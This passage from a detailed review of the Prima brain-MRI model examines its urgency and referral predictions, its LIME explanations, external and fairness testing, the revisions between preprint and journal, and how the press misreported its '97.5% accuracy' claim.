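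For a real comparison, several radiologists would need to read the same studies as Prima without seeing the original reports. Other specialists would have to decide the correct answers, using laboratory results where these exist. Three specialists labeled 800 examinations for the London group's test, so the work is feasible. But a random sample of 800 Michigan studies would include only about one case of Dandy–Walker malformation, so the researchers would have to add cases of rare diseases.

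## Predicting urgency and the right specialist

Besides scoring the 52 diagnoses, Prima predicts how soon a radiologist should read a study and which specialists the patient should see. Lyu and colleagues derived the correct answers for training and testing these predictions from each study's existing labels. They used a fixed table that lists each diagnosis with its priority (normal, medium or high) and the neurologists or neurosurgeons who treat it. For example, a subdural hematoma is high priority, while an arachnoid cyst or a scan with no significant findings has a lower priority. A study with several diagnoses presumably takes the highest priority among them.

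With the table, doctors did not have to rate more than 200,000 studies by hand. A hospital that disagreed with some entries could also change them and train a new probe. But the priorities contain no information beyond the 52 labels, so the priority test is closer to a second way of scoring Prima's diagnoses than to a test of a separate skill.

Predicting urgency is more forgiving than predicting a diagnosis, because confusing two diagnoses matters only if they differ in urgency. Prima's lowest diagnostic AUROC is for arachnoid cysts, but if it misses a harmless cyst and treats the scan as normal, the error matters little to the radiologist.

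### Training the priority probe

The group trained a probe to turn each study's embedding into three numbers, one for each level, that add up to one. The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the number for the correct level. If the correct level is high and the probe gives it 0.6, the loss is 0.51, no matter how the remaining 0.4 is split between medium and normal.

This ignores the order of the levels, although calling a high-priority study normal is a worse mistake than calling it medium. The group also tried two losses that take the order into account. A binary ordinal loss replaces the three-way choice with two yes-or-no questions about whether the study is above normal and whether it is above medium. A probe gets both wrong if it calls a high-priority study normal, but only one wrong if it calls the study medium. Ordinal metric learning trains the network to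 place neighboring levels closer together than distant ones.

Cross-entropy gave the best results overall, and the group doesn't explain why. Perhaps the order of the urgency levels helped little because the levels come from a table of diseases, and a medium-priority disease doesn't look halfway between a healthy brain and a hemorrhage. The worst mistake, confusing normal and high, was also already the least common.

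The group gave extra weight to rare diagnoses but doesn't mention doing the same for the rarer urgency levels. Without such weights, the three numbers should be closer to real probabilities, but the most common levels will tend to get the highest numbers. Suppose the probe gives 0.45 to medium and 0.40 to high. Medium is the most likely level, but a 40% chance of an emergency is a good reason to read the scan soon, so a worklist should use all three numbers, not just the largest.

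### From scan to queue position

The group combined the probe's outputs into a single priority score between 0 and 1 but doesn't give the formula. A simple one would add the output for high to half the output for medium.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two outpatients have scans on a Saturday afternoon, when 40 studies are already waiting. One has an arachnoid cyst, and the probe gives 0.70 to normal, 0.25 to medium and 0.05 to high, for a score of 0.175. The other, scanned slightly later, has a subdural hematoma and gets 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75 in the same order, for a score of 0.85.

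If the radiologist reads studies in order of arrival, at 15 minutes each, the patient with the hematoma waits more than ten hours. If the worklist sorts studies by score and only three others score above 0.85, the wait falls to 45 minutes. The patient with the cyst then waits longer, which probably does no harm.

Now suppose the probe mistakenly gives the hematoma a score of 0.30. Every later study with a higher score will go ahead of it, so the patient could wait longer than with no sorting. A hospital would need to limit how long any study can wait.

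### What a correlation of 0.69 leaves uncertain

Over the test year, Prima's priority scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the priorities from the table. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, at 0.68 to 0.70, because the test included nearly 30,000 studies. But the scores account for only about half the variation in the assigned priorities (0.69 squared is 0.48).

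The same correlation can describe very different systems. Take 1,000 studies, of which 400 have normal priority, 400 medium and 200 high, and two invented systems that sort them into the three levels:

| Correct priority | A: normal | A: medium | A: high | B: normal | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 295 | 85 | 20 | 325 | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 90 | 190 | 120 | 80 | 300 | 20 |
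| High | 5 | 15 | 180 | 20 | 60 | 120 |

When the levels are scored as 0, 1 and 2, both systems have a correlation of 0.69. Like Prima, both confuse normal with high less often than any other pair of levels. But system A identifies 90% of the high-priority studies, while system B identifies only 60%. System A also raises more false alarms, 140 compared with 25 for system B.

A system can get a high correlation without distinguishing urgent diseases from less urgent ones. If it perfectly separated the 400 normal-priority studies from the rest but treated medium and high priority alike, its correlation would be 0.87.

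A hospital would therefore need to know Prima's sensitivity for high-priority studies and the number of false alarms at the same threshold. If a fifth of Michigan's 80 or so brain MRI studies a day were high priority, as in the example, Prima would miss five or six of them a week at 95% sensitivity and about one a week at 99%. A hospital that reads every scan within hours can tolerate more misses than one where some patients wait a week.

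The hospital would also need to know the sensitivity for each type of emergency. Because brain infections are much rarer than strokes and bleeds, a system could miss most of them and still catch 95% of high-priority studies.

### Where the table departs from real urgency

A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a problem is new. An old, shrinking subdural hematoma gets the same priority as a fresh one that needs urgent surgery. The 73-year-old man's brain metastasis was stable, but the table gives it the same priority as a newly discovered one. Even if the label did show which problems were new, Prima would have trouble telling these cases apart without earlier scans to compare.

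The group describes a child for whom this difference mattered. The child had a catheter to drain fluid from the brain, and a first scan showed slightly enlarged fluid chambers. The catheter later failed, and a second scan showed that the chambers had swollen as fluid built up. Ranking the scans by enlarged chambers alone would give both the same priority, although only the second showed an emergency.

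Prima's diagnostic output did reflect the change. Its raw score for enlarged chambers rose from 1.1 to 5.5, or from about 0.75 to 0.996 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1. This is a single case that the group chose, but it suggests that Prima's embeddings contain some information about severity. Using that information would have done little to improve the priority probe's score, because under the table the probe is scored only on whether it gets the category right.

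The table also can't assign a high priority to an emergency that isn't among the 52 diagnoses. One example is a clot in the veins that drain the brain, which needs prompt treatment. If the clot hasn't yet caused bleeding, swelling or another finding on the list, the study counts as normal, and a high priority from Prima would count as an error.

Urgency depends on the patient as well as the disease. An intensive care patient may be having a scan because of a brain hemorrhage that doctors are already treating. The same hemorrhage in someone who came in from home with a headache could change that person's care that day.

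The group used neither doctors' ratings of individual studies nor patients' later outcomes. As a first check on the table, several radiologists could feasibly rate a few hundred studies. Researchers could also look up which patients had emergency surgery or went to intensive care within two days of the scan. That measure is flawed, since quick action by doctors may keep a patient out of intensive care, but unlike the table, it would connect the scores to outcomes that matter to patients.

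### Choosing a specialist

The referral probe works like the diagnosis probe. It scores each specialty separately, so one patient can get several referrals. The neurosurgical referrals cover six areas: general, pediatric, skull base, trauma, tumor and blood vessels. The nine neurology areas include stroke, epilepsy, cancer, memory and thinking, and neuroimmunology, which deals with diseases such as multiple sclerosis.

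The mean AUROC was 85.1% for neurosurgery and 89.1% for neurology. Lyu and colleagues had reported the same figures, and the same correlation for priority, in February 2025, before they gave Prima any patient histories. The results therefore almost certainly come from the images alone.

Neurosurgery may have scored lower because it includes injuries and malformed blood vessels, which are among Prima's weaker diagnoses. Scores also differed between specialties in ways the averages don't show. The group gives a spread of 6.0 points for neurosurgery. If this is a standard deviation, at least one of the six areas must be more than five points from the average, meaning below about 80% or above about 90%.

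Both averages are AUROCs, which measure how well Prima ranks patients. ScienceBlog reported them as "accuracy", which makes them sound like the share of patients Prima sent to the right doctor. With a typical curve for an AUROC of 85.1%, a threshold that flags 80% of the patients who need a given specialist would also flag about 26% of those who don't. If 50 of 1,000 patients needed a trauma surgeon, Prima would flag 40 of them along with about 250 who didn't, so about one in seven recommendations would be correct.

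The correct answers again came from the table, not from doctors' actual referrals. The group's example is that a patient with newly diagnosed multiple sclerosis should see a neuroimmunologist. But the label covers everyone with the disease, and the recommendation, though correct, is useless for people who have seen such a specialist for years and are having a routine follow-up scan.

This method works poorly for epilepsy. Doctors usually refer patients to an epilepsy specialist because of seizures, which a scan doesn't show. A scarred hippocampus can cause epilepsy, but it isn't among the 52 diagnoses. If a patient's scan shows nothing else, the test counts the patient as not needing an epilepsy specialist and penalizes Prima for suggesting one.

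### Predictions and automatic alerts

The university's announcement describes more than the test covered. Fromson writes, citing Hollon, that Prima "can automatically alert providers" to conditions such as hemorrhages and strokes, and can recommend whether to notify a stroke neurologist or a neurosurgeon as soon as the scan is finished. That speed is realistic because Prima needs only seconds and its priority scores don't require a history taken from a finished report.

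The group tested only how well Prima's scores agreed with the table, so the results can't show whether an alert would have reached the right person or led to faster treatment. Currents' *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* lists flagging critical findings among the aims of systems like Prima, but says the clinical impact of these systems will depend on how well they perform in the real world. The trade article *AI Diagnosis for Acute Medicine* presents AI triage as the developers' vision and reports that they are planning studies of how Prima would fit into hospital work.

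Alerts also require more accurate predictions than a sorted worklist does. If a worklist moves a harmless scan up by mistake, a radiologist reads it a little early, but a false alert interrupts a specialist who may be treating someone else. At Michigan's volume, system A from the example would send about 26 alerts a day, 11 of them false. Each day, system B would send about 12 alerts, two of them false, but would miss six emergencies.

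## Checks on explanations, outside scans and fairness

A model can get the right answer by relying on the wrong features of a scan. For example, many patients with a brain tumor have had surgery, so a model could identify tumors partly from openings in the skull. Lyu and colleagues therefore checked which parts of a scan Prima's predictions depended on. They also tested Prima on scans from outside Michigan and compared its performance across groups of patients.

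### How LIME finds the important parts of a scan

The group used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that works on almost any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. For each explanation, the researchers gave Prima one sequence from a study. They made 3,000 versions of it, each with a random set of volume tokens removed, and had Prima score every version for the diagnosis in question. LIME then fits a simple formula to the 3,000 results:

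score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if a version keeps token *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Versions closer to the original count more in the fit. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much token *i* raises the score, and the researchers colored the highest-weighted blocks on the scan.

The formula is only an approximation, so LIME is better at showing where the useful information is than at showing how the model uses it. Suppose a tumor fills two blocks, and Prima's score is 8 if a version contains at least one of them and 0 if it contains neither. If all four combinations are equally common and count equally, the best fit has *b* = 2 and a weight of 4 for each block. These weights correctly pick out the two blocks, but the formula predicts that removing just one would lower the score by 4, when it would actually change nothing.

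Removing parts of an image can also produce inputs unlike any the model has processed before, which makes its outputs hard to interpret. This matters less for Prima because its training included scans with tokens removed at random. The size of the blocks is a bigger limitation. Each block spans an eighth of the image's width and height and is four slices deep. If the image covers 24 centimeters on each side and the slices are 4 millimeters thick, a block measures 3 by 3 by 1.6 centimeters, so LIME can't show whether Prima responded to a small lesion or to the tissue beside it.

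### Three patients over time

The group applied LIME to three patients, each with scans from before and after a major change. The first had a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumor that surgeons had partly removed. On the earlier scan, Prima's top predictions were low-grade glioma and traces of surgery. Seven years later, a new area took up contrast, and a biopsy showed that the tumor had become malignant. Prima's raw score for high-grade glioma rose from 0.72 to 9.35, and LIME gave high weights to the blocks with the new contrast.

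The group describes this in a figure as a more than tenfold increase, but ratios of raw scores mean little, because a raw score of zero corresponds to a probe output of 0.5, not to the absence of disease. On the probe's scale of 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.9999. Training gave extra weight to positive cases, which inflates the scores for rare diseases, so 0.67 is less alarming than it looks for a patient whose tumor was still low-grade. If 2% of the training studies showed a high-grade glioma, the two scores would correspond to real probabilities of about 4% and 99.6%.

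The second patient had a brain abscess, which surgeons drained and antibiotics cleared. Prima's raw score for abscess fell from 5.44 to 0.50. On the first scan, its top predictions also included high-grade glioma, a reasonable confusion because both can appear as a bright ring after contrast. After treatment, its top predictions were mostly signs of surgery and damaged tissue, but they also included brain metastasis, which the group's account of the patient does not explain.

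The third was the child with the failed catheter, whose score for enlarged fluid chambers rose as fluid built up.

All three scores moved in the right direction. Because the group chose the cases, the scores show that Prima can track a large change, but not how often it does.

### Overlap with marked tumors

The group also used LIME on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumor scans on which experts have outlined the tumors. It counted how often the blocks with the highest weights overlapped with the outlined area, and compared this with blocks chosen at random:

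| Blocks considered | LIME | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83.2% | 10.2% |
| Top 3 | 98.0% | 27.8% |
| Top 10 | 99.6% | 62.1% |

Lyu and colleagues emphasize the 98.0% figure, which is almost certainly the share of cases in which at least one of the top three blocks touched the tumor, regardless of where the other two were. If one random block has a 10.2% chance of touching the tumor, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.898³, or about 28%, which matches the random result in the table. The result for the single most important block is a stricter test, and that block missed the tumor entirely in about one case in six.

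Even 83.2% is far above chance and is good evidence that Prima's tumor predictions depend mainly on the tumor. Openings in the skull can't explain the result, because the BraTS images had the skull removed. For the same reason, the test can't show whether Prima relies on such openings in ordinary hospital scans, which include the skull.

The overlap also shows only where Prima found useful information. A glioma, a metastasis and an abscess can all form a bright ring in the same place, and a model that confused them could still have perfect overlap. The group goes too far when it writes that Prima's predictions "are aligned with clinical reasoning" if LIME highlights diseased areas, because a radiologist's reasoning includes why the ring suggests one disease and not another.

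A more informative check compared the important blocks for two diagnoses on the same images. In a child with a tumor of the cerebellum, the important blocks for the tumor were at the back of the head, while those for enlarged fluid chambers were in the chambers. The group found similar differences between a metastasis and the swelling around it, and between a bruise and the midline shift it caused. Prima was therefore not just reacting to whatever looked most unusual. These are again selected examples, though, and the group doesn't report the overlap for scans that Prima misdiagnosed.

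The LIME analysis also left out the patient's history, so its maps wouldn't show whether the words "known glioma" in the history had raised a score. Lyu and colleagues promise "explainable differential diagnoses" in the journal abstract, but a doctor would get a map of important regions for each diagnosis, without reasons for choosing one over another.

### Sensitivity on public datasets

To test Prima on scans from elsewhere, the group used four public datasets of patients with diseases on its list. It kept the Michigan diagnosis probe and measured sensitivity:

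| Dataset | Disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Glioma | 97.5% |
| Stroke dataset | Large-vessel stroke | 89.8% |
| NYUMets (New York University) | Brain metastasis | 88.3% |
| UCSF-BMSR (University of California, San Francisco) | Brain metastasis | 81.7% |

The BraTS result is encouraging because those scans have the skull removed, while Prima had trained on scans with the skull in place. Prima's scores on the two metastasis datasets differ by almost seven points, so its performance seems to vary between hospitals even for the same disease. This may be because the San Francisco patients were having radiosurgery, which doctors often use on very small tumors, and the thick slices Prima uses can blur those.

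These figures don't include false alarms. A program that answered "yes" to every scan would score 100% on all four datasets. The results therefore depend heavily on the threshold, which the group doesn't give. If it was 0.5, the test was fairly easy. Because of the weighting in training, a score of 0.5 means that a patient is as likely to have the disease as the average patient in the Michigan archive. For a disease found in 2% of studies, Prima would at that threshold flag everyone whose estimated chance was above 2%.

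Zhao and colleagues ran a test that counted false alarms. They combined largely the same public datasets with meningioma cases and 3,984 scans of healthy people, for 18,343 studies in total. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. Prima scored 89.3% for glioma, 78.8% for stroke, 70.8% for meningioma and 64.7% for metastasis. A system with 88% sensitivity for metastasis but only 41% specificity would get about the same metastasis score. When Prima had to choose among the four diseases and "healthy", its balanced accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 20% for guessing.

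These results are much weaker, but they come from a harder test. Zhao and colleagues retrained Prima using the original training recipe and tested it zero-shot. At Michigan, the trained probe did much better than zero-shot use, so it would probably have done better here too.

The results were also unstable. On a subset with the same healthy scans and about five-sixths of the stroke cases, Prima's score for stroke fell from 78.8% to 61.2%. Leaving out a sixth of the cases can't cause such a large drop by itself, so something else about the images or the procedure must have differed. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how many false alarms the finished system would raise at another hospital, and no better estimate has been published.

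Other recent work also suggests that good scores at a model's home institution don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) tested several foundation models, including NeuroVFM, a later Michigan model, on scans of people with dementia, Parkinson's disease or neither. On T1 and T2 images from 75 people, NeuroVFM had a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, the same as guessing among three categories. Parkinson's disease is hard to detect on ordinary MRI, which explains part of the low score. But a network the researchers trained on the task from start to finish reached 48.2%, so the scans did contain some usable information.

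The Michigan group has since widened its outside testing. Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL, a model from November 2026, on 24 public datasets from 21 countries.

### Autism, dementia and brain age

The group also tried Prima on questions outside its 52 diagnoses, using public datasets on autism (ABIDE) and dementia (ADNI and OASIS-1). The Michigan probe has no output for autism or Alzheimer's disease, so the researchers trained a small new classifier on Prima's embeddings for each task. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested the classifier on each part in turn after training it on the other four. Lyu and colleagues report that the results matched or exceeded those of earlier models other researchers had built for these tasks.

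This tests Prima's embeddings, not Prima as a diagnostic tool. Each classifier was trained and tested on scans from the same dataset, so the results don't show how Prima would do at a hospital where it had never been trained. The autism test used little of Prima's design. Each person in ABIDE had only one sequence, so the group used the sequence transformer and left out the part that combines sequences.

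The same method estimated each patient's age from the brain scan, with a mean error of 5.6 years. This test used Michigan's own patients, and the error looks fairly small given their wide range of ages. If ages were spread evenly from 0 to 95, always guessing the midpoint would give a mean error of about 24 years. Researchers are interested in brain age because a brain that looks older than it is may be a sign of disease.

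Prima's training gave it some relevant guidance for both age and dementia, though much less for autism, so these tasks do not entirely test new abilities. The group considers them such a test because the shortened radiology reports contain neither the patients' ages nor their clinical diagnoses. However, the shortened report on the 73-year-old man lists "age-appropriate brain volume loss", which suggests an older patient. Brain shrinkage, which is common in Alzheimer's disease, is also one of the 52 diagnoses.

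### How the group measured fairness

Patients in rural areas and those scanned at weekends wait longer for their reports at Michigan, and the group wanted to know whether Prima would treat them equally well. Its main measure was equality of opportunity, which requires that patients who have a condition are equally likely to get a flag whatever group they belong to. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 for patients who have the condition and *Ŷ* = 1 for those whom Prima flags, groups *a* and *b* should satisfy

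P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group *b*)

This fairness measure compares two sensitivities. The February 2025 preprint by Lyu and colleagues used only this measure. The December version also compares some false positive rates, as a stricter standard called equalized odds requires.

The researchers then subtracted the whole study population's sensitivity from each subgroup's. If Prima caught 84% of cases in a subgroup and 88% overall, the gap would be −0.04. They drew 200 patients at random from the subgroup and 200 from the population with matching diagnoses, so that a difference in diseases wouldn't look like unfairness. The same patient could be drawn more than once. They did this 20 times and tested whether the subgroup's sensitivities tended to be lower. They treated a gap of 0.1, or ten percentage points, as the threshold for clinical significance.

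Comparing each subgroup with the whole population makes gaps look smaller, because the population includes the subgroup. If Prima caught 84% of cases in women and 92% in men, and women made up 55% of the cases, the overall sensitivity would be 87.6%. Women would be 3.6 points below that figure and men 4.4 points above it, although the difference between women and men would be 8 points.

### Results by subgroup

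The group found no significant gap in sensitivity by population density, region, scan day, race, sex, insurer or scanner maker. It also calculated the AUROC for each subgroup:

| Patients divided by | AUROC | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 90% in the smallest counties, 91–92% in the others | 2 points |
| Region | 90% in the Upper Peninsula and the northwest, northeast and southwest; 91% in the southeast and out of state | 1 point |
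| Scan day | Weekday 91%, weekend 91%, holiday 90% | 1 point |
| Race | White 91%, Black 90%, Asian 90% | 1 point |
| Sex | Female 91%, male 91% | 0 |
| Age | 91% for under 34, 34–61 and over 61 | 0 |
| Insurer | 91% for Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance | 0 |
| Scanner maker | Siemens 90%, Philips 92%, GE 92% | 2 points |

These results make a large general disadvantage for any of these patient groups at Michigan unlikely, and most of the differences are within the reported margins of one or two points. Differences can be larger within one type of disease, but the researchers found only small ones between the sexes. For strokes, the AUROC was 90% for women and 88% for men, and for tumors it was 92% for women and 91% for men.

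The difference between scanner makers could matter at a hospital with a different mix of machines. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* also found that New York University's model performed fairly evenly across age, sex and race, but varied more between scanner makers on T2 and FLAIR images. Most of that model's training scans came from Siemens machines.

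### The gap at ages 34 to 61

Prima had significantly lower sensitivity for patients aged 34 to 61 (*P* < 0.01). This gap appears in the supplementary results of both versions of the preprint, but the main text describes performance as equitable across age, and the journal abstract by Lyu and colleagues states that Prima "demonstrates algorithmic fairness across sensitive groups".

The researchers suggest that middle-aged patients may have a wider variety of diagnoses than children or older people. This explanation isn't very convincing, because they had matched the comparison patients by diagnosis. Prima apparently ranks middle-aged patients as well as others, since the AUROC was 91% in all three age groups. But it may give them lower scores overall, so that fewer of those who are ill pass a shared threshold. A hospital could correct this with a lower threshold for that age group, but this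 would cause more false alarms.

The gap could also be due to chance. The team compared about 30 subgroups, and a few unusual results are expected from that many tests, although the team adjusted for this.

### Why "no significant gap" doesn't prove fairness

A test that finds no significant difference may not be precise enough to detect one. Suppose the estimated sensitivity gap for a subgroup is −3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to +2. The result isn't significant, because the interval includes zero, but the subgroup's sensitivity could still be eight points lower. To show that Prima is fair, the researchers would have to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the whole interval falls within it. Their ten-point threshold could serve as that limit, but it is generous. If Prima detected 90% of strokes overall and 81% in one group, it would miss strokes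 in that group at nearly twice the overall rate, and the nine-point gap would still be within the limit.

The design also makes the *P* values hard to interpret. Drawing the same patients again adds no new information about the subgroup, but the statistical test treats the 20 draws as independent. With 2,000 draws, a gap of half a point would probably look significant, and with five draws, a gap of three points could easily not. The problem is worst for small groups. The researchers also compared combinations of sex, race and region and found gaps below ten points. But if a combination included only 30 patients, 200 draws would use each about seven times, and the result would still depend on those 30 people.

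The fairness test can also miss unequal performance because its correct answers came from radiology reports. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with the same disease, and radiologists report it in 90 patients in the first group but only 70 in the second. Prima, which learned from such reports, flags 90% of the reported cases and none of the others. The cases that radiologists missed count as healthy, so Prima's measured sensitivity would be 90% in both groups and it would pass the test. Its real sensitivity would be 81% in the first group and 63% in the second.

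Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that radiology reports "can be a source of bias". Shortening the reports may have removed some biased wording, but it can't restore a diagnosis that a radiologist never made. They also compared Prima's results across four Michigan radiologists and found AUROCs of 91 or 92% for each, so Prima doesn't seem to depend on one radiologist's habits. That comparison wouldn't reveal an error that all four tend to make.

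## From preprint to journal, and the claim of 97.5% accuracy, 2025 to 2026

Three accounts of Prima share the same title, but their differences affect how good the model looks. Lyu and colleagues posted the first on the preprint server Research Square on February 7, 2025. They posted the article on a second server that September, revised it there on December 16, and published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on February 6, 2026. The September and December files have the same listed size, so most of the changes may date from September or earlier.

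### How the claims changed

Many people read only the abstract of a scientific article. The three abstracts compare as follows:

| | February 2025 | December 2025 | Journal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 90.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| "Prospective" test | Yes | No | No |
| Number of test studies | 30K | 30K | 29,431 |
| Lead over other models | "by a large margin" | No size given | No size given |
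| Claim to be the first model of its kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim that Prima can help reduce unequal delays | Yes | Yes | No |

The rise from 90.1% to 92.0% comes from adding patients' histories, not from reading the images better. None of the abstracts mentions the histories, so someone comparing them would probably conclude that the group had built a better network.

The loss of the word "prospective" matters because doctors tend to give more weight to prospective studies, in which researchers normally settle their methods before the data come in and so can't adjust them to suit the results. The system that scored 92.0% didn't exist during the test year, which ended in May 2024, because it relies on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released that July. Some graphs in the December version still have axes labeled "prospective AUC", although the methods section in the February version had already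 described the test as "offline".

The claims about rival models changed the most. In February, Lyu and colleagues gave Prima a lead of over 30% in the main text and an average lead of more than 35% in a figure caption. By December, they had removed both numbers and added a comparison with BLIP-2, which came within 2.1 percentage points of Prima.

The journal abstract also makes more modest claims about Prima's novelty and its effect on delays. Both changes make sense, because the London group had an earlier system and nobody had tested whether Prima shortens waits. The claim of algorithmic fairness remains.

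By December, Lyu and colleagues had also added comparisons of false positive rates between groups of patients, analyses of combinations of sex, race and region, calibration tests, and descriptions of cases in which Prima struggled. The journal's reviewers probably asked for some of this. Overall, the revisions made the article more careful, with the main exception of the headline AUROC, which became higher and harder to interpret.

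### The number of test studies

The journal abstract gives 29,431 test studies. Both preprint versions give 29,435 in the description of the test and 29,438 in the section on computing. The group doesn't explain the differences, but a few files may have failed at one step and not at another. The largest difference, seven studies, is too small to affect the mean AUROC noticeably.

In the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI*, Fromson gave a larger number than any of these and wrote that the team had tested Prima on "more than 30,000 MRI studies". This may come from the "30K" in the earlier abstracts, which is a fair rounding, but "more than" is wrong. The error is harmless, though it is a reason to check the announcement's other numbers.

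### Where the 97.5% may come from

The most widely repeated of those numbers is Prima's claimed "up to 97.5% accuracy" in detecting neurological conditions. Fromson doesn't name the condition, the group of patients or the exact measure, and leaves out AUROC, perhaps because fewer readers know the term. The source of the 97.5% is unclear. It isn't in the journal abstract, and neither preprint version reports that accuracy for any diagnosis in its text or figures. It also can't be Prima's best AUROC, which was 98.5% from images alone and 99.7% with patients' histories.

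The closest match to the 97.5% figure is Prima's sensitivity of 97.53% on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumor scans. Everyone in BraTS has a glioma, so sensitivity and accuracy are the same number there, and calling the result "accuracy" would be mathematically correct. It would still be a poor summary of Prima's performance, because it covers one type of tumor in a prepared set of scans from outside the Michigan test.

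Another possible source of the 97.5% figure is a table of further measures for each diagnosis, which Lyu and colleagues list in the preprint but don't include. The best accuracy in that table could easily be about 97.5%. If the scores of patients with and without a high-grade glioma follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.7% means that sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all about 97.4% at some threshold. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so this is a rough estimate, but it means the match with BraTS could be a coincidence.

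### What "up to" leaves out

Whichever source is right, "up to" refers to the best of several results. On the four outside datasets, Prima's sensitivity ranged from 81.7% to 97.5% and averaged 89.4%.

The best result also tends to be partly luck, especially when there are many to choose from. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of each of 52 diagnoses in the long run, and researchers test it on 100 patients with each diagnosis. By chance, some measured sensitivities will be above 90% and others below, and the highest will typically be about 96%. An announcement could advertise "up to 96%", although the model is no better at that diagnosis than at the other 51.

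Prima's AUROC does seem to vary a lot between diagnoses, so its best results aren't necessarily flukes. But that variation is another reason not to judge the model by its best result.

### Accuracy and AUROC for a rare disease

Accuracy is also a bad measure for the rare conditions on Prima's list. At the rate in the training data (335 of 221,147 studies), about 45 of the 29,435 test studies would show Dandy–Walker malformation. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% for the malformation (these are invented figures, not Prima's results):

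| | Malformation | No malformation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 1,470 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 27,920 |

The model's accuracy is 95%. If its scores for patients with and without the malformation follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. Yet only 43 of the 1,513 patients it flags, about 3%, have the malformation.

A model that always answered "no" for this disease would make 45 errors, an accuracy of over 99.8%, while a model with 97.5% accuracy would make 736. So for a rare condition, 97.5% accuracy is easy to achieve and doesn't show that a model works.

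The same sensitivity and specificity would be much more useful for a common condition. If 20% of patients had it, about 83% of those flagged would actually be ill. The accuracy would again be 95%, so a doctor can't tell from accuracy alone which situation applies.

A hospital could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. If the invented model's specificity rose to 99.9%, it would raise only about 29 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged patients would have the malformation. But it would find only 26 of the 45 patients who have it. The AUROC would be 99% at both thresholds.

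### How the press reported the result

News and trade outlets mostly repeated the announcement's figure. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New AI-Powered Model Shows Promise in Reading and Diagnosing from Brain MRIs* (2026) quoted it word for word, along with the count of "more than 30,000" studies. Murphy, in the specialist site Radiology Business, changed the wording to "accuracy as high as 97.5%" and didn't mention AUROC.

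Other writers changed the meaning. Iversen (2026), in *AI model from University of Michigan reads brain MR scans in seconds*, reported accuracy of up to 97.5% "across a broad range of neurological disorders". The 97.5% is a best result, so it can't describe a broad range, and a reader could easily think Prima does about equally well on all of the disorders. MedBound Times' *Prima AI Model Interprets Brain MRI Scans in Seconds with 97.5% Accuracy* omits "up to" from its headline, which presents the best result as Prima's general accuracy.

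The Business Standard's *Scientists develop AI model that can read MRI scans in seconds* put the 97.5% in the same sentence as the 30,000 scans from the one-year test. The announcement makes the two easy to connect, since both numbers appear within a few paragraphs. If the 97.5% comes from BraTS, the connection is false, because the BraTS scans weren't part of the one-year test.

SciTechDaily, a popular science site, wrote on the day of publication that Prima had identified conditions "with accuracy reaching 97.5 percent". In April, the University of Michigan published nearly the same sentence in *AI Revolutionizes Brain MRI Diagnosis*. Both pages probably took the number from the same announcement, though a reader who found both might think that two sources had confirmed it.

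Murphy also made Prima sound closer to hospital use than it was by writing that it "was configured" to alert the right specialist to critical findings, although the group had not tested any alerts. Murphy left out Fromson's statement that the research is at an initial stage of evaluation, and wrongly called Prima a "video language model".

EMJ's *New AI Model Reads Brain MRI in Seconds* stayed closer to the journal abstract, describing a health system-wide study in which Prima outperformed general and medical AI models. This description is accurate, but it does not indicate how small Prima's lead was over the best competing model trained on the same labels.

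### Comment from outside the group

Independent expert comment on Prima is scarce. In the announcement, Fromson and Murphy quote only people who worked on the article. One is Vikas Gulani, the chair of Michigan's radiology department, who praises the project's "tremendous, scalable potential". Gulani has relevant expertise but is a co-author, so the praise isn't an outside assessment.

The closest thing to one comes from Currents, a publication of the Neurocritical Care Society, whose members treat patients with life-threatening brain conditions. Besides cautioning about real-world performance, it contrasts Prima with CT tools that give quick answers to narrow questions, and welcomes the move toward systems that deal with the complexity of MRI.

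Prima's diagnoses are 52 separate yes-or-no predictions, so Currents is a little too generous to Prima when it says that systems of this kind don't reduce MRI to "a simple yes/no output". A doctor would have to work out how the predictions fit together and whether they explain the patient's symptoms.

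## Later models from Michigan and elsewhere, 2025 to 2026

The Michigan group had described two newer models, HLIP and NeuroVFM, before Prima appeared in a journal in February 2026. A third, Neuro-VL, followed in November. All three were trained on the same hospital archive as Prima, so comparing them gives some idea of which parts of Prima's design worked and which limited its performance.

### HLIP

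Like Prima, HLIP (hierarchical attention for language-image pre-training) learns by matching whole studies with shortened reports. Zhao and colleagues shortened the reports with Prima's method but changed how the network processes the images.

Prima reduces each sequence to 1,024 numbers before it compares sequences, so its later stages can't use any detail lost at that point. HLIP has no such bottleneck and no separate autoencoder. It resizes each sequence to 48 slices of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, eight slices deep. That gives 1,176 tokens per sequence, or 11,760 for the ten sequences that HLIP takes from a study at each training step.

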